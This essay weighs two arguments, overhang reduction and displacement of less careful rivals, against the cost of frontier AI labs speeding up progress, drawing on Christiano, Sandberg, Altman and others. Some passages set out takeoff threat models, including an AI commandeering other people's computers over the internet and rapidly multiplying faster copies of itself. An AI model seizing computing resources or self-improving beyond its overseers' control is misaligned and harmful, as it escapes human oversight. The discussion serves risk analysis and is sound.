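# Overhang reduction and displacement of less careful rivals: two arguments set against the cost of an AI lab's acceleration

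## The acceleration cost and the two arguments set against it

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence also say that it may be extremely dangerous. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) commits the company to operating as if the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI systems generally smarter than humans) are existential. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from the same year, urges serious preparation for transformative AI that may arrive within a decade. Both companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their spending, researchers and products speed up the whole field, so they probably bring dangerous AI closer, however good their safety work may be.

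Defenders of such labs commonly reply with two arguments. The overhang argument is that progress now leaves less unused hardware and fewer undiscovered methods that could cause a sudden jump later. The displacement argument is that a careful lab takes the place of less careful ones. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Why earlier arrival counts as a cost

Acceleration here means how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of a lab's work. It is harmful because it leaves people less time to prepare. Safety researchers have fewer years to learn how to control powerful systems, legislatures have fewer sessions to write and test rules, and everyone else has less time to adjust to changes in work and public life.

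Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) sets out the complaint that harmless chatbots burn "timeline", the time left before superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He illustrates this with forecasts from the site Metaculus. In 2022 its forecasters expected superintelligence around 2043, and a year later they expected it in 2031. Counting from 2023, this cut the time left for researchers working on control from twenty years to eight. A product that hurts nobody can therefore still bring forward the date at which a later product might hurt a great many people.

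The twelve-year figure is a shift in a forecast, and Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Part of the shift may also reflect what people learned about how near the technology already was, and no lab would have caused that part.

In its statement, OpenAI favours a gradual transition because this gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. The disagreement is over which period matters most, and whether moving faster now would leave more time later, when it would be more useful.

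### Measuring against a counterfactual

A lab's acceleration is the time between when a capability arrives and when it would have arrived if the lab had not existed or had not acted. Nobody can observe this counterfactual date, and the order in which labs release their models is a poor guide to it.

Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that much smaller companies had their own image generators within months of OpenAI's DALL-E. The rivals may already have been close behind, in which case the same systems would have appeared only a little later without OpenAI. Alexander instead thinks each release moved everyone forward together and gave OpenAI no lasting lead. The release dates fit both readings. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the rivals were already working on such systems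 or started because of what OpenAI had shown, and how much money followed each demonstration.

The size of the acceleration cost also depends on the counterfactual. Supposing that OpenAI had never existed removes years of research and everything that research provoked in others, which is far more than the one product launch removed by supposing that it had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers), one commenter was willing to grant that ChatGPT had raised total AI investment by 2 to 5 per cent. The commenter guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. This guess covers only one product's effect through investment, and the same comment allows that ChatGPT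 sped things up in other ways, so it cannot be used as an estimate of a whole lab's effect.

### The overhang argument

The argument concerns the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast if this period is short and slow if it is long. Feedback drives the process, as AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do a larger share of the research.

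"Slow" is relative here. Another Astral Codex Ten post summarises a model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that about three years would pass between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them, with superintelligence following within another year. He measures from an earlier point than the definition above does, and his result still counts as the gradual scenario. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

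An overhang is a stock of unused inputs to AI progress that could be drawn on quickly and so cause a sudden jump. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Most of the debate concerns compute and algorithms.

A hardware overhang is computing power that exists but is not yet used for the most capable AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the case in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software is written, so there can be many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

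Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argued that this tends to make an early arrival of human-level AI gradual and a late one sharp. If software is the easy part, the first human-level AI runs at the limit of what its makers can afford, so they have no spare machines for extra copies and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the hard part, hardware keeps improving for years past the level that a human-level AI requires, and when the missing insight arrives, the AI's owners can immediately run many copies, or a bigger or faster version. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

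An algorithmic overhang is the set of improvements in methods that existing hardware and models would allow but nobody has yet made. In Astral Codex Ten's reconstruction of the argument, heavy research now finds the easy improvements, and compute then limits progress. Growth in compute is easy to see, and it is slow because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set. If researchers don't find the easy improvements first, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find them itself and become much more capable without new hardware.

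Put as strongly as a few lines allow, the argument is that the easy gains will be made sooner or later. If people make them now, with weak systems and time to look at the results, those gains cannot all arrive in a burst when the systems are dangerous. The earlier start buys a slower finish. This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A stock of unused hardware or undiscovered methods exists, and it is large enough to affect the takeoff.
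2. Capability work done now drains that stock, and does not refill it at the same time.
3. The slower progress later is worth the earlier start.

The overhang argument supports a shorter wait only if waiting tends to make the takeoff faster. If the takeoff would be slow either way, a longer wait would be better, since it gives more time before the danger and the same time near it.

### The displacement argument

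Here the starting point is that investors want to fund frontier AI, customers want to buy it and able people want to build it. If a careful lab stays out, others will serve that demand. If it goes in, it draws away some of the money, staff and customers that a less careful company would have had, and people who test more thoroughly and are readier to stop end up in charge of some of the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's founding argument has roughly this shape. Again there are three premises:

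1. The lab takes a rival's place, and does not simply add one more competitor.
2. It is safer than the rival whose place it takes.
3. Rivals do not speed up or cut corners in response.

The displacement argument is easy to confuse with what Astral Codex Ten calls the race argument. Suppose that a careful lab is two years ahead of everyone else. It could slow down now and let researchers spend two more years on today's chatbots, or it could keep its lead and spend those two years just before dangerous systems appear, when researchers can learn more from the models they have. The race argument requires a lab that has a large lead, keeps it until it is needed, and is then willing to give it up for safety. The displacement argument requires less, because even a lab in third place displaces a rival if a worse company would otherwise have been third.

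### Five quantities

The premises are matters of degree, and five quantities express the degrees. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Returned share (r) | The fraction of time lost to acceleration now that comes back as slower progress later | A lab brings AI forward by ten months, and progress near the end then takes four months longer than it would have: r is 0.4 |
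| Relative value of later time (v) | How much a month close to dangerous AI is worth for reducing risk, compared with a month now | One late month does as much good as three present ones: v is 3 |
| Displacement rate (d) | The fraction of a lab's work that replaces work others would have done and does not add to the total | Without the lab, other companies would have done 70 per cent of the same work: d is 0.7 |
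| Safety advantage | How much less risk a lab creates than the rivals it displaces would have created in the same position | The lab would run a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe where the displaced rival would run 8 per cent: the advantage is three percentage points |
| Race effect | The extra speed or reduced caution that a lab's presence causes in its rivals | A rival cuts two months of testing in order to release first |

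The overhang argument depends on both r and v. It has little force if few months come back, or if late months are no more valuable than present ones. The displacement argument depends on the other three, and a race effect can undo a real safety advantage. For example, a contribution to *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, an online forum discussion, argues that Anthropic may be one of only two or three serious competitors at the frontier, and that its presence may push OpenAI to release models with less safety testing.

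In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander set conditions for any plan that uses up time now, and several of them match these quantities. The plan had to yield extra time later, and a little of that later time had to be worth a lot of present time. He added a condition that no ratio captures, which was that companies and governments had to do their part when the stakes rose, with labs using their lead for safety when they could use it for lucrative products. He doubted that any of these conditions would hold.

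### Small, offset or good

Defenders of frontier labs often shift between three claims that need different evidence: that the acceleration is small, that something offsets it, and that it is good.

The guess that ChatGPT's effect on investment sped up AI by one or two weeks supports the claim that acceleration is small, which would leave little to offset. But it also limits the overhang argument, because r is a fraction of the time lost, and a fraction of two weeks is a matter of days. A defender cannot easily claim both that a lab hardly moved the date and that its progress made takeoff much slower. The displacement argument can still hold when acceleration is small. When d is close to 1, the lab adds almost nothing to the total, so it causes little acceleration, but its safety advantage still applies to all the work it took over.

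Either argument could be right and still offset only part of the harm from acceleration. Someone may believe that faster progress now slows progress later, conclude that a lab did less harm than it seems, and still wish the lab had gone slower. The two arguments show that acceleration is good only if the offsets exceed the harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to claiming that they do in 2023, when he wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Someone may also call acceleration good because of what AI may do for medicine or prosperity, but that is a separate argument and doesn't reduce the risk.

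Another mistake is to treat an argument for gradual release as an argument for fast research. Astral Codex Ten points out that OpenAI's case for letting society adapt step by step would support releasing one system, waiting until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and only then releasing the next. It is a case against building in secret and publishing all at once. Justifying full speed also requires the overhang argument or some version of the race argument.

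### From 2010 to 2026

The overhang idea is older than any of the labs now using it. Sandberg's 2010 post, which reported a talk he had given with Carl Shulman, already suggested that if AI looked likely to arrive late and abruptly, one response was to remove the software obstacles to it sooner, though he presumed this would be very hard. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quoted the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn warning that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. OpenAI's founding in 2015 exposed difficulties with the other argument, that a careful lab can displace less careful rivals. Its founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI, but people who had hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, would proceed slowly and without rivals saw it as the start of a race, as Astral Codex Ten recalls with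 some bitterness.

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. The dispute became widely public in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, with Altman's statement and the replies to it. By 2026 the leaders of the labs were themselves worried about speed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to go beyond transparency rules because of the pace of progress, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the industry to control the pace of frontier AI development.

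## What an overhang consists of, and whether labs use it up or add to it

### Where the term comes from

Shulman and Sandberg arrived at the idea of a hardware overhang by questioning a popular forecast. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) describes the argument for it, which they found in Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and others. Computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, the software for human-level AI will probably follow within another two decades, and so such AI will probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg doubted that the software would follow so readily from the hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that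 progress in AI depends on rare insights that have to come in order, so that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and the overhang is the resulting gap between hardware and software.

This origin is awkward for anyone who uses the idea to defend fast progress. If the missing insights come in order and at their own pace, a lab can do little to hurry them by spending money. Sandberg presumed this, and one precaution he listed was deliberately slowing Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubles every couple of years. The lab's defender has to assume instead that more research now brings the insights sooner.

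Later writers used the word to measure something different. Tallinn, as quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck*, counted other people's computers as well as the machine running the first AI, because he expected that AI to take them over through the internet. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page cites. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) uses the same phrase for a large amount of cheap computing power that AIs could use to copy themselves until they outnumbered people, with some running thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

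Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea more general. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom models the speed at which a system improves as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). A ready supply of anything useful lowers recalcitrance. Extra hardware that a project could buy would do this, and so would a last key insight that arrives when everything else is in place. Bostrom adds "content", the knowledge people have already written down, which a machine that reads quickly could absorb.

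In 2018, AI Impacts again defined overhang by hardware alone, but included any computers that their owners could divert to AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk*, was more concerned with price. As hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligent AI, including small teams with no money for safety staff. In his worst case, anybody can build one on a personal computer.

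These definitions can give opposite answers about the same event. Suppose someone builds human-level AI next month, using a tenth of the computing power that the richest company could pay for. The world has far fewer chips than it will have in ten years, so the overhang is small if measured by the supply of chips. But the AI's owner could spend ten times as much the following month, so the overhang is large if measured by unspent money. This difference puzzled some readers of Altman's 2023 statement, which linked short timelines to a small overhang. They thought short timelines plainly implied a large one, because companies had barely begun to spend. Both were right, since Altman was referring to the supply of chips and the readers to unspent money. One of the posts that LessWrong files under the term is titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*, which on that site is a request to drop the phrase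 and say what one means.

### Four stocks

It helps to keep four things apart. The speeds in the last column are rough judgements.

| Stock | What fills it | What drains it | How fast someone could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the world | Chip factories and better chip designs | Putting idle chips, or chips doing other work, to use on the most capable AI | Weeks or months for chips already in data centres, years for chips that nobody has made yet |
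| The share of chips and money that does not yet go to the largest models | Profits, evidence that AI pays, and chips made for other purposes | Each more expensive training run | Months to a few years, because buyers need finance, buildings and electricity |
| Undiscovered methods | Faster chips and better models, which make new methods workable | Research | Years at the pace of human researchers, perhaps months if AI does the research |
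| Abilities of existing models that nobody has drawn out | The training of each new model | Further training, better instructions, added tools and wide use | Days to months, with no new chips |

Unlike most stocks, such as coal, chips are not consumed when they are used, so a chip that runs a mediocre model today can run a much better one tomorrow. A lab that "drains" the chip stock is only keeping the chips busy, and AI companies have kept nearly all the suitable ones busy for some years. Lovely reported in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, early in 2024, that the compute used to train AI models had grown about a hundred-millionfold since 2010, that supply had not kept up with demand, and that Nvidia reportedly had 88 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs.

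AI's chip supply has grown more from AI taking a larger share of production than from increases in production. One participant in an online exchange about AI forecasts said AI accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the volume of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The same participant said individual AI companies were increasing their hardware spending three- to fourfold each year while total chip production grew much more slowly.

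That cannot go on for long. From 20 per cent, the share can rise at most fivefold. If the whole industry's demand triples every year and production hardly changes, AI takes everything in about a year and a half, and the participant calculated that on existing trends it would need more than all of TSMC's output by 2027. After that, hardware for AI can grow only as fast as companies build factories. A single developer could keep going somewhat longer by merging with others or buying up old chips, which might yield a further tenfold increase, or about two more years. The 20 per cent is a rough figure and no longer fresh, and if spending has gone on outrunning production the true share is now higher. Still, this is the clearest case of a stock that labs really are using up, with slower progress as the natural result. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has tried to estimate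 how much time the slowdown gives back. (A fixed supply of chips also means that one lab's purchases leave fewer for its rivals, which helps the displacement argument.)

Researchers can only guess how many methods remain undiscovered. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, each one a factor of ten, will remain when AI can fully automate AI research. It equates this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, because effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, has lately grown about tenfold a year. But much of that growth came from buying more chips. A common estimate for methods alone is a three- or fourfold gain each year, or about half an order of magnitude. An extra year of human research before the dangerous period would therefore use up roughly 3 to 10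 per cent of the gains that Forethought assumes will remain. Nobody has measured those gains, but if the assumed range is anywhere near right, a lab that brings several years of discoveries forward still leaves most of them undiscovered.

Even a large stock need not cause a jump in capability. Before any AI that makes excellent use of spare hardware, there will probably be one with slightly worse methods that uses the same hardware fairly well, and before that a worse one still. Capability then climbs quickly, but in steps. This reasoning fails if a single insight separates the systems that can use the hardware from those that cannot, which was the case that worried Sandberg. *Superintelligence 6* contains a similar objection to Bostrom, that developers will probably have used up the stocks of both content and hardware before AI reaches human level. An AI clever enough to learn from the whole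 internet would surely have read most of it while becoming clever, and a project would surely have bought more hardware if it was cheap and helpful. Language models have since supported the point about content, because their developers train them on a large part of the public web from the start.

Abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of a model are harder to see. OpenAI cites the change from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models easier to steer. That change also reduced this part of the overhang. GPT-3 had acquired most of its knowledge in its original, expensive training, and comparatively cheap training on people's ratings then made that knowledge far more useful. Public release has a similar effect, since millions of users try things that no lab would think of. But every newly trained model adds abilities that nobody has noticed yet.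 This part of the overhang is therefore a reason to release and study existing models, but not to hurry the training of the next one.

### What a frontier lab drains and what it fills

A frontier lab uses up unspent willingness to pay for training. When its training run costs ten times as much as the last one, that tenfold increase can no longer come as a surprise later, and its competitors usually raise their spending too. The lab also uses up the easy discoveries, and its products bring out abilities in the model that would otherwise have gone unused.

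The same lab adds to other parts of the overhang. Its orders give chip makers reason to expect that new factories will pay for themselves. Its data centres last for years, as do the power lines and cooling that the next system will also need. Its staff learn how to train very large models, a skill that used to be rare, and they take it with them when they move to a rival or start a company. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, presents data centres, chips, models and products as a single system in which more capable models lead to better products, which in turn bring more demand and use. OpenAI now has its own chip for running models, Jalapeño, which she says delivered more peak output per kilowatt on a public benchmark than the commercial systems in the comparison.

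A single chip purchase can first reduce the overhang and later add to it. A lab that outbids a phone company for existing chips uses up some of the overhang within months. The higher price then encourages a chipmaker to build a factory, which opens some years later and adds to the world's supply of chips for as long as it runs. The purchase will mostly have reduced the overhang if dangerous AI arrives before the factory opens, and mostly have added to it if dangerous AI arrives afterward. If governments or the labs themselves stop training larger models after the building boom, the new chips will be available to whoever starts again.

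Using up one part of an overhang can also leave more of another. Forecasters often treat capability as depending on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. On that assumption, a lab that reaches a given capability with ten times as many chips does so with methods only a tenth as efficient. This leaves an extra tenfold improvement in methods to be found when AI becomes able to look for it. A lab that reaches the same capability by finding better methods leaves fewer of them to find, and gets there while the world has fewer chips. So the overhang argument is a better defence of research on methods than of buying hardware. Frontier labs do both, and their spending on hardware has grown enormously in recent years.

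### Altman's claim and his chip plans

In a February 2023 statement, Altman favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff. He wanted short timelines because they seemed to make coordination easier and seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, since the compute overhang would be smaller. The second reason matches Sandberg's case of an AI that already runs at the limit of affordable hardware. As Lovely explains it, the supply of chips could then limit the speed of the takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz similarly thought a slow, continuous takeoff more likely if timelines are short, partly because the compute overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later.

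The claim was modest. In the same statement, OpenAI said it expected even a transition that started slowly to go pretty quickly in its final stages, and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely predicted that he would not get it, but noted that even one per cent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chip-making equipment, and that more chips would both bring AGI closer and make the takeoff faster. The plan would therefore have enlarged the overhang that Altman had given as a reason to hurry. The Effective Altruism Forum page for *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety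 Strategy* has a blunter version of the complaint, that nobody can try to multiply investment in hardware many times over and then cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to push ahead.

One defence of the plan came out of a long online argument about it. If investors had ignored AI for twenty years while chip prices halved every two and a half years, computing power that now costs $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion after eight halvings. A single company could then buy it all at once, with no experience of the systems it was about to build. With heavy spending today, the chips arrive in batches and each batch goes straight into AI, so developers see what goes wrong before the next one comes.

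The same defender offered some invented but useful numbers. If the hardware for one AI worker equal to a person costs $500,000, and the world spends $900 billion a year on it, the AI workforce grows by 1.8 million a year. That would be a startling change in the economy, but governments would have time to notice it. He added that many of the new chips would suit only one type of AI model, so a very different AI could not easily commandeer them.

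His opponents replied that he had made the wrong comparison, since nobody was proposing that investors ignore AI for twenty years. They compared takeoff with and without a vast new supply of chips in an industry already spending heavily, and argued that the extra chips could only speed it up. The defender largely conceded this but denied that a faster takeoff would be a sudden one. Specialisation isn't much comfort either, because factory owners will make whatever sells, and a large supply of specialised chips would free older factories to make general-purpose ones.

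In one thought experiment from the same exchange, everyone on Earth falls asleep for twenty years and wakes to find everything as they left it. AGI comes twenty years later, and the takeoff is no faster or slower. In another, a century of progress in every field happens overnight, and AGI comes at once, as does everything after it. The date AGI arrives therefore doesn't in itself determine the speed of the takeoff, which depends on whether some necessary input grows more slowly than the rest. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should push forward everything except that input.

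In his 2023 argument, Altman treats chips as the slow input, which is a strong reason not to build chip factories. If insights are the slow input, as Shulman and Sandberg thought, building more factories is even worse, because chips accumulate while everyone waits for the insight. The defence does show that steady spending is safer than decades of neglect followed by a rush, but it does not justify the chip plan. Neither premise supports building data centres on the scale that has followed.

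McAleese had already given a different reason for labs to spend heavily on hardware. If a few large companies keep buying as much hardware as money allows, one of them will probably build the first superintelligent AI, and large companies are easier to inspect and can afford safety teams. This argument depends on who builds superintelligent AI first, so the objection about takeoff speed doesn't refute it. But he warned that the strategy could also speed up AI and easily do more harm than good. He thought it might be better to slow hardware progress, or to let only trustworthy organisations use large amounts of hardware.

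### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI with present methods would kill everyone, reject the overhang argument outright. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they dispute the idea that change must be gradual as long as the smartest AIs already use most of the world's hardware.

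Yudkowsky and Soares begin by discussing thresholds in intelligence. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was continuous but far too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might likewise be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs smarter than people, each thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for such gains in efficiency, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

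The other half of the reply is that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a lab trains a system on 100,000 chips for several months, and each copy then needs 80 chips to run. As soon as training ends, the same chips can run 1,250 copies, so there is an overhang even though every chip was in use throughout.

The claim that full use of the world's chips prevents a jump faces a nearly decisive objection. Chips already in use can be switched to something better, and the end of a training run frees many of them at once. The comparison with the human body is weaker evidence for a jump. It shows that a much more efficient mind is possible, but not that an AI could reach that efficiency quickly or with existing chips.

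A more careful version of the argument is only that an AI arriving early meets a smaller overhang than one arriving late. This is still true, because the end of training would also free chips in the later world, and there would be more of them. But the reply makes this difference much less important. Suppose the early AI has a tenth as many chips to draw on. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel the difference. Human researchers, who improve methods three- or fourfold a year, would need about two years to achieve that gain, and AI researchers could need much less time.

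The overhang argument is stronger when it concerns undiscovered methods. If the danger is that an AI could find efficiency gains for itself, then finding some of them first does leave it fewer to find. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute this logic, and their objection is instead about how many gains remain. Human research achieves about half an order of magnitude each year, and 6 to 16 orders of magnitude are left, so a lab would have to bring forward a very large amount of research before the AI ran short of things to discover.

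## How much of the time lost now is returned later

A lab that removes only part of an overhang may still slow later progress a little, and a little extra time later might make up for losing much more now. In 2023, Christiano put rough numbers on this trade by supposing that AI looks as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. He guessed that powerful AI would then arrive only about half a year early, because progress also depends on investment growing, computers improving, people training, and companies turning models into products, all of which take time. Impressive AI speeds all of this up, but by less than a year. The world therefore loses a year now and gets half a year back later, which offsets the loss if later years are worth twice as much as present ones.

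### The break-even formula

Write a for the time lost now, r for the returned share and v for the relative value of later time. The calculation becomes:

net loss = a(1 − rv)

Because of the acceleration, the world loses *a* months now and gets *ra* months back later, each of which does as much good as *v* present months. The lab does net harm if *rv* is less than 1 and net good if it is more than 1. In these three cases, the world loses twelve months now (*a* = 12), and each later month does as much good as two present ones (*v* = 2).

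| r | v | How much earlier dangerous AI arrives | Net loss, in present months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 months | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 months | −9.6 (a gain) |

The middle row is Christiano's guess. The values 0 and 0.9 are the ends of the range he allows for one kind of AI work in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). These are all judgements, and nobody has measured r.

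Even in the middle row, dangerous AI arrives six months sooner. Breaking even means that the shorter time left does as much good as the longer time would have. A government whose safety law comes into force on a fixed date still has six months less before dangerous AI arrives.

To break even, v has to equal 1/r. If a quarter of the lost time is returned, each late month must be worth four present ones, and if a tenth is returned, ten. If none is returned, no value of v is high enough.

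AI's help with research also moves the two quantities in opposite directions. Near the end, AI systems will probably do much of the research. A late month will then be more valuable because more safety work gets done in it, but the same systems will also get through the remaining capability work faster, so less time will be returned. Christiano expected these effects to cancel out. If AI doubles the pace of both kinds of work, v doubles, r halves and rv stays the same. A defender of a lab who raises v because AI helps with safety research therefore also has to lower r because AI speeds up capability work.

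The argument about ChatGPT in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is partly about r, the fraction of lost time that is returned later. Christiano thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks later. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, which implies that 11 to 14 of the fifteen weeks were returned and r was between 0.7 and 0.9. His critic put the effect at eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does. Over the same fifteen weeks, that puts r between slightly below zero and about 0.5. Neither of them calculated r, and the critic may not have accepted that GPT-4 would have had the same effect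 on the public. Still, the ranges implied by two well-informed people for the same launch don't overlap, which gives a lab little to rely on.

### When acceleration stopped paying

By the same reasoning, Christiano thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further growth would have been slower, because researchers would already have made the easy discoveries and companies would already have been paying for larger training runs.

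In a more extreme version, GPT-4 is trained in 2012 for $250 million on a larger number of worse computers. A much larger successor would then have been prohibitively expensive, and AI would already have been using far more of the world's computing hardware. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion, the feedback process in which AI improves AI, might have been several times slower from that starting point. He gave a similar reason for his work on RLHF, saying he would much rather training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the higher figure leaves less room for a sudden increase.

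In these hypothetical histories, spending happens years earlier but chips stay as they were. A lab today cannot spend earlier without affecting chips, because its orders also increase the supply.

He believed that acceleration had probably gone from net beneficial to net harmful around the time of GPT-3. By 2023 society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had, so losing a month did more harm. The field was also on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude very quickly, whatever any one lab did. He held this view tentatively, and thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had been beneficial, because good safety work had hardly begun.

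The turning point follows from the definition of v as the value of a late month relative to a present one. This ratio must approach 1 as the present gets closer to the dangerous period. Acceleration breaks even with half the lost time returned when v is 2, but four-fifths must be returned when v is 1.25. The overhang argument therefore weakens over time even if r stays the same, and a lab that accepted Christiano's figures in 2023 could not simply reuse them in 2026.

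### Agents as dry tinder

Christiano's most favourable example is the language-model agent, a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model to plan and take steps that people can read. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered a great deal to AI's capabilities, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder". Early work on agents would use up some of it, and he guessed that for each day by which such work accelerated AI, half a day would be returned later.

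He also liked agents for a separate reason. An agent built from a weaker model, working in steps a person would understand and approve, seemed to him safer than one very large model doing the same job in ways nobody can follow. This benefit is not part of r, and would count in favour of agents even if none of the lost time were returned. The two reasons together made him tentatively positive about faster progress on agents. He still strongly discouraged people from working on agents as a way to improve safety, since capability researchers would find the improvements anyway. He wanted testers to publish more about what AI systems could do, and guessed that the benefits would be five to ten times the harm from any acceleration this caused.

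A footnote to the same post matters more for frontier labs than the example does. Christiano writes there that r averages zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by exactly a day. It is above zero in neglected areas, which people can easily expand later, and below zero in areas that already have heavy investment. A negative r means acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. He thought r was probably above zero for software and spending on machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power.

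So the figure of 0.5 does not apply to a frontier lab as a whole. If half of a lab's acceleration comes from better methods, with an r of 0.5, and half from spurring the production of more and better chips, with an r of −0.5, the lab returns none of the lost time on net. The figure for agents is also dated. Developers have since made agents central to their products, and by Christiano's own account an area that attracts heavy investment is no longer dry tinder.

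### How r depends on the way progress works

Some people believe that momentum turns any acceleration now into a larger one later. Christiano thought theoretical analysis and the last ten years of AI both pointed strongly the other way, but he didn't give details of either, and he said he hadn't seen the opposing case laid out. A small worked example shows what each side needs to assume.

Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 32 times today's level, which is five doublings, or five years, away. A lab now finds a trick that immediately doubles capability. If nobody else would have found the trick in those five years, and progress continues at the same rate, AI becomes dangerous in four years instead. The world loses a year because of the trick and gets none of it back later, so r is 0.

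Suppose others would have found the same trick at the end of year three. Without the lab, capability reaches 8 by then, jumps to 16 with the discovery, and reaches 32 at the end of year four. With the lab, capability starts at 2 and also reaches 32 at the end of year four. The lab puts everyone a year ahead, but only for the first three years. With the lab, the climb from 8 to 16 takes a year instead of happening at once, which returns the full year lost at the start, so r is 1.

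The value of r falls in between when others would have found part of the gain without the lab. If they would have found half of it, measured in doublings, danger comes after four years with the lab and would have come after four and a half without it, so r is 0.5. Knock-on effects lower r. If the lab's demonstration attracts so much money that danger comes after two and a half years, rather than the four it would have taken without the lab, r is −0.5.

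The date of rediscovery also matters. If the lab finds an obvious trick that others would have found next month, the lost time is returned next month, when time is worth about what it is worth today. Then r is 1, v is also about 1, and the lab has done neither harm nor good. Acceleration is beneficial only if the lab finds something that others would have missed for years and then found just as AI was becoming dangerous. Christiano considered the lack of RLHF and similar ideas an especially poor reason for progress to be slow now, because the ideas are fairly obvious and developers could add them quickly later. This supports a high r, but the more obvious an idea is, the sooner the lost time is likely to be returned.

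### Conjecture's objection

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), attacked the whole line of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It saw no clear distinction between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. It argued that anyone who draws out what existing models can do makes AI more capable and brings the dangerous level nearer.

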